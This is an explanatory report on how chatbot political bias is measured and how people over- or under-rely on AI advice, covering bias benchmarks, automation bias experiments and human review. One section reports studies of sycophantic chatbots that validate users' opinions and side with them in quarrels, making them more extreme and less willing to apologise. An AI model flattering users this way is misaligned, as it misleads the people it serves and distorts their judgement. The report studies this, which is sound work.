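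OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The grader checked answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones.

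Strongly worded liberal questions distorted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. This might reflect a political lean, but the questions also differed in ways other than politics. One liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. Its conservative counterpart says the country is being invaded and asks why the army doesn't make the border safer. The liberal question contains an accusation of racism against opponents, while the conservative one contains a policy proposal. To isolate the effect of politics, a tester would have to match the questions on features like these.

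OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so a low overall rate is weak evidence that bias is rare in those that do. If one response in 100 is political, up to 1 per cent of political responses could be biased. If only one in 1,000 is political, up to 10 per cent could be. A buyer should ask for the rate among political responses.

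Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. For example, one request asked for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy, and its pair asked for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. The main score, even-handedness, measured whether the two answers were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt |
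|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its chatbot before each conversation. Claude's prompt included instructions on even-handedness that closely match the test's scoring criteria, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. The five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may therefore come partly from the instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results and that it could not keep every condition the same.

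Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own, so it may have favoured itself, though two competitors still scored higher. GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude on 92 per cent of pairs. But if both graders called 90 per cent of pairs even-handed, they would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance, and 92 per cent is only about 56 per cent of the way from there to perfect agreement. In a similar evaluation, people agreed with each other on 85 per cent of pairs, which is barely better than chance if they also called about 90 per cent even-handed.

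The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay and gets a polite summary of both sides has reason to complain if a user with the opposing view gets the essay they asked for. The appendix therefore shows a disagreement about what even-handedness means, which more test cases would not resolve.

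Neither company's main score shows the direction of a bias. On Anthropic's test, a chatbot that favoured the left in nearly all its uneven pairs could score the same as one that favoured each side equally often. A tester should report how many pairs favoured each side, as in the paired tests for status quo bias.

These models are no longer the companies' latest. In a 2026 report, Anthropic said its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, generally perform about as well as earlier ones on prompts related to bias and integrity. That category is broader than political neutrality, so anyone relying on a current product's neutrality would need to look up its political scores.

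### Why the tests disagree

Users thought most companies' models leaned left, while four of six models scored at least 94 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right because the models had different tasks. In the users' study they answered direct questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, whereas in Anthropic's test they responded to mirrored requests to help each side in turn. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides may still recommend abolition when someone asks what the country should do.

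The tests also covered different models, since the users' study came out in May 2025, before Grok 4 and GPT-5. This could explain why xAI's models did badly in one test and well in the other, although the change of method could also explain it. But in both tests, Google's models did well and OpenAI's did worse than Google's.

A single score can also hide political leanings that differ by issue. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models, whose developers don't publish their weights, scored much higher on cultural progressivism than open ones. They argue that tests should measure several dimensions separately. A chatbot that leans left on immigration and just as strongly right on taxes would average out as neutral, even though voters on both sides would object to some of its answers.

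Their results also suggest that model graders can misjudge political slant. When the models classified news articles, they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. Comparing two answers for helpfulness may be easier than identifying an article's politics, so these errors don't invalidate the companies' tests. But a company that asks a model "Is this answer left-wing?" should check its verdicts against those of people from both parties.

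### The politics of the people who judge

People are also biased when they judge political balance. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported an experiment in which 144 Stanford students watched the same American television reports on the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. The students rated the reports from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour). Pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. The pro-Arab students thought that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable, while the pro-Israeli students thought that 16 per cent were.

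In what psychologists call the hostile media effect, partisans on both sides see the same report as slanted against them. So complaints from both sides don't prove that a chatbot is neutral, because both sides would probably complain about a moderately slanted one too.

The effect can't easily explain the results of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. If it were the only thing at work, Democrats should have thought that the models leaned right, and they thought the opposite. Suppose, with invented figures, that Republicans put a model 0.5 points to the left and Democrats put it 0.1 points to the left. If the hostile media effect adds the same amount to the Republican figure as it takes from the Democratic one, the slant is the average, 0.3, and the effect is 0.2. The two effects may not be equal. But as long as partisanship makes Democrats see models as further right than they are, and Republicans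 see them as further left, the slant lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. (This breaks down if people of both parties simply expect technology companies to be left-wing and rate the answers accordingly.)

A related bias, the false consensus effect, affects the people who write the tests. It is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own choices and opinions. In 1977 Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that 33 per cent would.

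Robyn Dawes later pointed out that such a gap can be rational. Someone who knows nothing about other students has one piece of evidence, their own choice. If they start by assuming that every percentage is equally likely, the standard formula for estimating the share of students who would say "yes" gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, after one "yes" and 33 per cent after one "no". That gap is slightly larger than the one in the experiment. Later experiments by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement gave better evidence of a bias, because people gave their own answer more weight than the answers of other individuals, which were equally good evidence.

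Polls are much better evidence of public opinion than a test writer's own views, and a writer who ignores them may put the "neutral" version of a question close to their own position. If everyone on the team votes the same way, nobody will notice. The company can give the questions and model answers to reviewers from each party, without saying which version is meant to be neutral, and ask them to rank the versions from left to right. If Democrats and Republicans both place the "neutral" version left of centre, the team should rewrite it.

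A company should report the ratings separately for each party, since a single average depends on how many people from each party took part. It should also have people rate answers to other users' questions as well as to their own, because users tend to see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

### Whether neutrality is attainable

Some argue that political neutrality is impossible because every standard is a political choice. Using the midpoint between two parties ignores everyone outside them, and giving both sides equal space treats their arguments as equally good. Hall warns that a neutral tone can reinforce the status quo, which is also a slant, and sees "no clean solution". Anthropic notes that political bias has no agreed definition, and that adding dimensions to a test makes any model less likely to pass.

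The choice of topics is political as well. Anthropic gave every pair equal weight. Suppose a chatbot favours the left by 2 points on each of 50 topics and the right by 1 point on each of 100 others. Its average lean is zero, but if voters care only about the first 50 topics, it leans left by 2 points on every topic they care about.

The other side accepts all this but argues that testing is still useful. Once a company has declared a standard, people who dislike it can still agree on the result. A socialist and a conservative may both think that mirrored requests are a poor test of neutrality, but they can count the refusals in each direction and get the same number. Buyers can also use the standard to compare products. Small differences between graders can't explain a gap as large as the one between 97 and 66 per cent on Anthropic's test, although the disagreement over Llama 4 shows that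 the size of the gap depends on the definition used. A simple instruction also made models seem less slanted to users, so companies can evidently move closer to at least one standard.

The second position seems right about comparisons, and the first about the unqualified word "neutral". Neither settles which standard a government should impose. Hall suggests that companies might instead offer several chatbots with different political outlooks, so that no single company dictates values to everyone. He worries, though, that people would then hear only what they already believe. The FTC's draft would allow such a chatbot if the company clearly disclosed the chatbot's outlook. The executive order's clause on developers also makes an exception for judgements that users can readily see. The Department of Energy's clause would still rule out a chatbot with a declared political lean, unless it produced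 political opinions only when a user asked for them.

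## Checking how people use the output and judge its neutrality

Software that passes every test can still lead to biased decisions, because people choose which of its outputs to act on. Suppose hiring software recommends 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups. A manager interviews all 50 from the first group but turns away 15 of the 50 from the second because they "don't seem right for the team". The software's impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for interviews is 35/50, or 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. An audit like New York's can't reveal this because it covers only the software. A checker also needs a record of each applicant's group, the software's recommendation and the final decision.

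### When people trust machines too much or too little

People follow a machine's bad advice because of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a moderator removes a harmless comment because a filter flagged it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, as when the moderator leaves up an abusive comment that the filter missed.

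The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, trace the term to a 2015 paper which found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. A 2019 paper instead reported algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer a machine's advice to a person's, especially on analytical tasks where machines seem more objective or consistent.

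*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, tries to reconcile these results by proposing that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Many people would therefore accept a machine's forecast of electricity demand but want a person to hear their grievance at work.

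Across studies of consumers, aversion to AI is slightly more common. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 measured effects from 76,142 people and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person judging the human option would be more favourable than a random person judging the AI option about 56 per cent of the time. The effect varies a lot between settings.

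People's stated preferences are a poor guide to what they do with a suggestion on the screen. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Even if a patient wants a human doctor and the doctor is wary of AI, the doctor may still accept the machine's diagnosis at the end of a long day. A survey in which staff say they are sceptical of a system therefore doesn't show that they check its answers.

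Users also miss biases they could have seen. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an experiment with hiring software, only 54 of the 130 people who worked with a biased algorithm noticed the bias. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company's software is fair. On average, people rated the biased algorithm as less fair and less objective than an unbiased one, but their opinion of algorithms in general didn't change, so they would presumably approach the next one the same way.

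### How wrong advice affects doctors

Most of the recent evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where experts can agree on the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

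| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, not with no advice, so some of each gap may come from right suggestions raising accuracy. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the figures describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI and can't be used to predict how often a real product would mislead them.

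Training doesn't fully stop people from relying on wrong output either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

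Doctors can also make worse diagnoses by ignoring a machine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 50 doctors, in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnosis. The model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Perhaps they dismissed answers that disagreed with their own, or didn't know how to question the model effectively.

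*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports the most reassuring result, which comes from a real clinic. An algorithm did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't, and separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatment plans found no significant differences. The doctors evidently weren't pasting in the chatbot's opinions. But automation bias is harmful when the chatbot is wrong, and the researchers had not planted any errors, so the trial doesn't show what the doctors would have done in that case.

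### What a flag is worth

People can also misuse a system by believing its output but misunderstanding what it means. Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. The system flags 9 of the fraudulent claims and 89 of the 990 honest ones. Of the 98 flags, 9 are correct, so the predictive value is about 9 per cent.

The seller can truthfully say that the system catches 90 per cent of fraud. An investigator who hears this may conclude that a flagged claim is 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, which confuses the share of frauds that get flagged with the share of flags that are frauds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of this mistake, in which mammograms detect 80 per cent of cancers and give false positives for 10 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per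 cent of those who test positive have it, yet doctors often put the figure at 80 per cent, which is the detection rate.

The flags are still useful for deciding which claims to check first. A flagged claim has a 9 per cent chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1 per cent for all claims, and only one of the 902 unflagged claims is fraudulent. The harm comes from treating a flag as proof of fraud, since an insurer that refused every flagged claim would turn down 89 honest customers to stop nine dishonest ones.

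Base-rate neglect can also lead to unequal treatment when a system's error rates are the same for every group. Suppose the insurer uses the system in a second region, where 50 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and both error rates stay the same. It flags 45 frauds and about 85 honest claims, so about 35 per cent of flags are right. An investigator who treats every flag alike will wrongly suspect 91 of every 100 flagged customers in the first region and 65 in the second.

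The simplest precaution is to print the local count beside the flag: "Of the last 98 claims flagged in this region, 9 were fraudulent." People tend to reason better about counts than about percentages, as with Tversky and Kahneman's question about heart attacks. To get that count, the insurer has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged claims, because relying on the decisions of investigators who trust the flags would make the system look better than it is.

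### When a skewed system meets base-rate neglect

Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system gets the base rates wrong. They asked 46 people in Britain to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that fit all three. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. For each patient, participants chose a disease, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

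Each participant judged 60 patients with each of two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90 per cent of cases were dengue. The researchers selected the patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time. Any difference in how participants behaved with the two tools therefore came from the kind of mistakes the tools made, not the number.

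Before any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, with odds of 0.63 to 1, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold, although they had read that colds are more common. The odds of dengue fell after advice from the balanced tool and rose after advice from the skewed tool. The interaction, which compares these two shifts, has an odds ratio of 2.00. The statistical model's coefficients give odds for dengue over a cold of about 0.5 to 1 after the balanced tool's advice and 1.1 to 1 after the skewed tool's. After the skewed tool's advice, participants therefore chose dengue, which they knew was very rare, slightly more often than a cold, the most common disease.

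Participants' answers drifted towards dengue even though they rejected most of the skewed tool's advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the tool's answer 12 per cent of the time with the skewed tool and 55 per cent with the balanced one. Those using the skewed tool seem to have noticed that something was wrong and become stubborn. The drift appeared even in their first answers, before they had seen any advice on that patient.

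The experiment was small, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan. The invented patients also didn't match the stated base rates, since the three diseases were about equally common in the balanced half. The results therefore show that advice moved people towards or away from the base rates they had read, but not that the balanced tool made them more accurate about these patients.

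### How bias passes from a machine to a person

Switching off a biased system won't remove the bias from people who have learned from it. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using an imaginary disease. Participants saw images of tissue made of dark and light cells and had to say which colour was more common, since a majority of one colour meant that the patient was ill. An AI gave advice that was right for five kinds of image and always wrong for the sixth, in which 40 per cent of the cells were dark. People working without the AI rarely made a mistake.

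In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI's advice misjudged 2.2 of the ten misleading images on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, the researchers switched the AI off partway through.

| Experiment and group | Errors on misleading images, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second: AI on, then off | 35% | 18% |
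| Second: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI on, then off | 37% | 33% |
| Third: AI off, then on | 7% | 37% |

People kept making the system's mistake after they stopped receiving its advice. They also made it on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which they had never received advice. The last row shows that practice did not protect people, since those who had already done the task well without help followed the wrong advice as readily as anyone else. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed errors in the advice.

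The participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and some may have needed a little time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels. A difference that lasts for 25 or 40 images might fade within an hour, and no participants came back the next day.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* traces a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of groups as more sad. They then showed the model's answers to 50 new people. Working alone, these people had answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. With the model,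 they did so 56 per cent of the time overall and 61 per cent in the last of six blocks. They gave each of these answers before seeing the model's answer for the same group, so they weren't copying it.

The model magnified the bias because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched 3 per cent of them to "more sad", it learned a bias of exactly 3 points. When they gave it random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it called every group "more sad". When the labels are random, a model predicts them best by always choosing the slightly more common answer. A comment filter that learns its raters' most common verdict magnifies their bias in the same way.

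When the new participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, their own hardly changed, so people didn't pass the bias on to each other in this way. Two further groups were misled about the source. One saw the model's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups picked up some of the bias, so the content of the advice and the belief that a machine produced it both seem to matter.

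The paper describes a feedback loop, but the researchers stopped after one round and did not train a new model on the second group's answers. In that round, a bias of 3 points in people became 15 in the model and then 6 in new people. If each later round doubled people's bias again, it would rise from 6 to 12 and then to 24 points. This projection is untested, and there is reason to doubt it, because participants who worked alone lost their initial bias within a few dozen trials. Developers can also break the loop by collecting some labels from people who have never used the system.

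A later experiment in the same paper used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85 per cent of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures for a second and a half each, then chose again. The share who picked the white man rose from 32 to 38 per cent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share fell from 28 to 27 per cent.

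Von Felten and colleagues' result is a partial replication with a different task and bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased model favoured the same racial group as the model, to almost exactly the same degree. By the same mechanism, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, so a company that fixes its system may also improve its staff's own judgement.

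### Why users call an agreeable chatbot unbiased

Two sets of experiments suggest that when users judge whether a chatbot is neutral, they are responding to something other than its neutrality. Companies often cite their users' opinions as evidence that a chatbot is neutral.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Some participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which validated their views, and others to a disagreeable one, which challenged them. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them when they could. Brief conversations with these chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made them more certain of those opinions, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased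 and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

The participants' mistake was to see no bias in the chatbot that argued for them. They weren't necessarily wrong to see it in the disagreeable ones, since a chatbot built to argue against its user isn't neutral. The researchers traced the change in people's opinions to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, and traced enjoyment to validation. Apparently, people don't notice that a set of facts is one-sided when it all supports their own opinion. The bias blind spot would predict this, because someone who thinks their own view is objective will think the same of a chatbot that shares it.

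Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal advice instead of politics. (The journal *Science* published the work in 2026.) They first measured how often 11 models endorse users' actions. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided they were. On average, the models gave the opposite verdict in 51 per cent of cases.

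Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI's answer that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to take their side or not to. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

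| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more inclined to use it again. These effects changed little when the researchers controlled for personality, age, attitudes to AI and other traits. In at least the first experiment, participants rated the sycophantic answer as better even though it contradicted what most people thought of the quarrel.

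High ratings from users are therefore weak evidence of neutrality, even when they come from both sides. Suppose one chatbot tells each user, conservative or progressive, that they are right, and 90 per cent of each group calls it unbiased. A second gives everyone the same balanced answer, and 60 per cent of each group calls it unbiased. Both groups rate the first more highly, although it misleads at least one of them whenever they disagree. If the company trains its next model on those ratings, that model will be more sycophantic.

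A checker can expose the first chatbot by asking it the same question twice, once as a conservative and once as a progressive, and showing both answers to the same readers. The survey in which 10,000 Americans judged the slant of 24 models was less open to this problem than star ratings given at the end of private conversations, because everyone judged answers to a fixed set of questions and the models had no user whose views they could match.

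### What human review can repair

When a company admits that its system makes biased errors, it often adds that a person reviews every decision. How much the review helps depends on whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's. Of the 98 flagged claims discussed earlier, 9 were fraudulent. If an investigator examined all 98 without being swayed by the flag, and had the same error rates as the system, about 8 frauds and 8 honest claims would remain under suspicion, and the predictive value would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. If the investigator agreed with every flag, it would stay at 9 per cent.

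The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such reviewers. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, and says the people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of automation bias. But people can be aware of a bias and still fail to control it, as the doctors with 20 hours of training showed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, add that current laws don't define adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

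Their own experiments tested a written warning, the simplest way to raise awareness, with the tissue images from their earlier work. In an experiment with 198 people, half read that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". Those who read the warning misjudged about 17 per cent of the misleading images while the AI was on and 13 per cent after it was turned off, compared with about 30 and 27 per cent for those who did not. In another experiment, with 243 people, the warning again reduced errors, but people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

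Vicente and Matute also compared two wordings of the same fact in a study of 175 students. The error rate on misleading images was 13 per cent among students who read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, 20 per cent among those who read that 80 per cent were correct and 29 per cent among those who read neither. They recommend stressing the errors, which seems sensible and takes no extra work, although the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The students who read neither later estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, which was close to the truth, so they had followed bad advice from an AI they knew made mistakes.

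A reviewer can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of more specific cues. Seventy-two doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a confidence score with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Wrong advice had lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan by about twice as much, though the two trials used different models.

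The light came from the average verdict of three other language models. They could probably recognise an error that a researcher had planted, since ChatGPT hadn't made that error itself. A model's own mistakes are harder to catch, because other language models tend to share them. Kohli found that nine graders were worth about two independent votes. A mistake that all the models share would get a green light, giving the doctor more reason to believe it. A hospital buying such a tool should ask how well it catches the model's own mistakes.

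Many researchers recommend that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. This stops simple copying. In the experiment with faces, people changed their answer in only a third of the cases where the model disagreed. But answering first doesn't stop slow learning. In that experiment and the one on dengue, people always answered first, and their first answers still drifted. Answering first also leaves a record, so a company can compare first and final answers with the truth and count how often reviewers gave up a right answer for wrong advice and how often they rejected advice that would have corrected them.

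Explanations of how the system reached its answer are another popular remedy, but Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tested various remedies and measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. Seven found a positive effect, five found a negative one and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not carry over to professionals. A company that adds a safeguard has to test it on its own reviewers, because fewer than half of these experiments found a benefit.

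### When people and a model together do better than either

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, reported by Yasseri and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The gains were larger in creating content, such as writing, while decision tasks showed losses. Most claims about unbiased software concern decisions, so having a person work with an AI doesn't guarantee good results.

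An invented example shows what a gain requires. Four-fifths of a bank's loan applications are routine and the rest are unusual. The model correctly judges 90 per cent of the routine applications and 50 per cent of the unusual ones. The bank's staff correctly judge 75 per cent of the routine applications and 80 per cent of the unusual ones.

| Who decides | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
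| Staff alone | 76% |
| Model alone | 82% |
| Staff overrule the model on a random fifth of applications | 81% |
| Staff decide the unusual applications, model decides the rest | 88% |

The last arrangement beats both because each side decides the cases it is better at. In the third, staff step in just as often but on the wrong cases, and the bank would do slightly better without them. So staff can improve the results even if they are less accurate than the model overall, but they have to know where it is weak, which is difficult if its mistakes look like its successes. Yasseri and colleagues cite work by Dell'Acqua and others on the "jagged technological frontier", in which workers with AI did better than unaided workers on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks beyond them.

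A company can measure the effect of its reviewers by planting errors among the recommendations they check. Suppose its hiring software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants in each of two groups. The company adds 100 wrong rejections from each group to the ordinary recommendations, and makes sure that none of them affects a real applicant. Reviewers catch 70 in the first group and 45 in the second. If they catch the software's own mistakes at the same rates, review will cut wrongful rejections to 3 per cent in the first group and 5.5 per cent in the second. Having a person check every decision would then help both groups, but it would also create a gap between them that the software alone did not produce.
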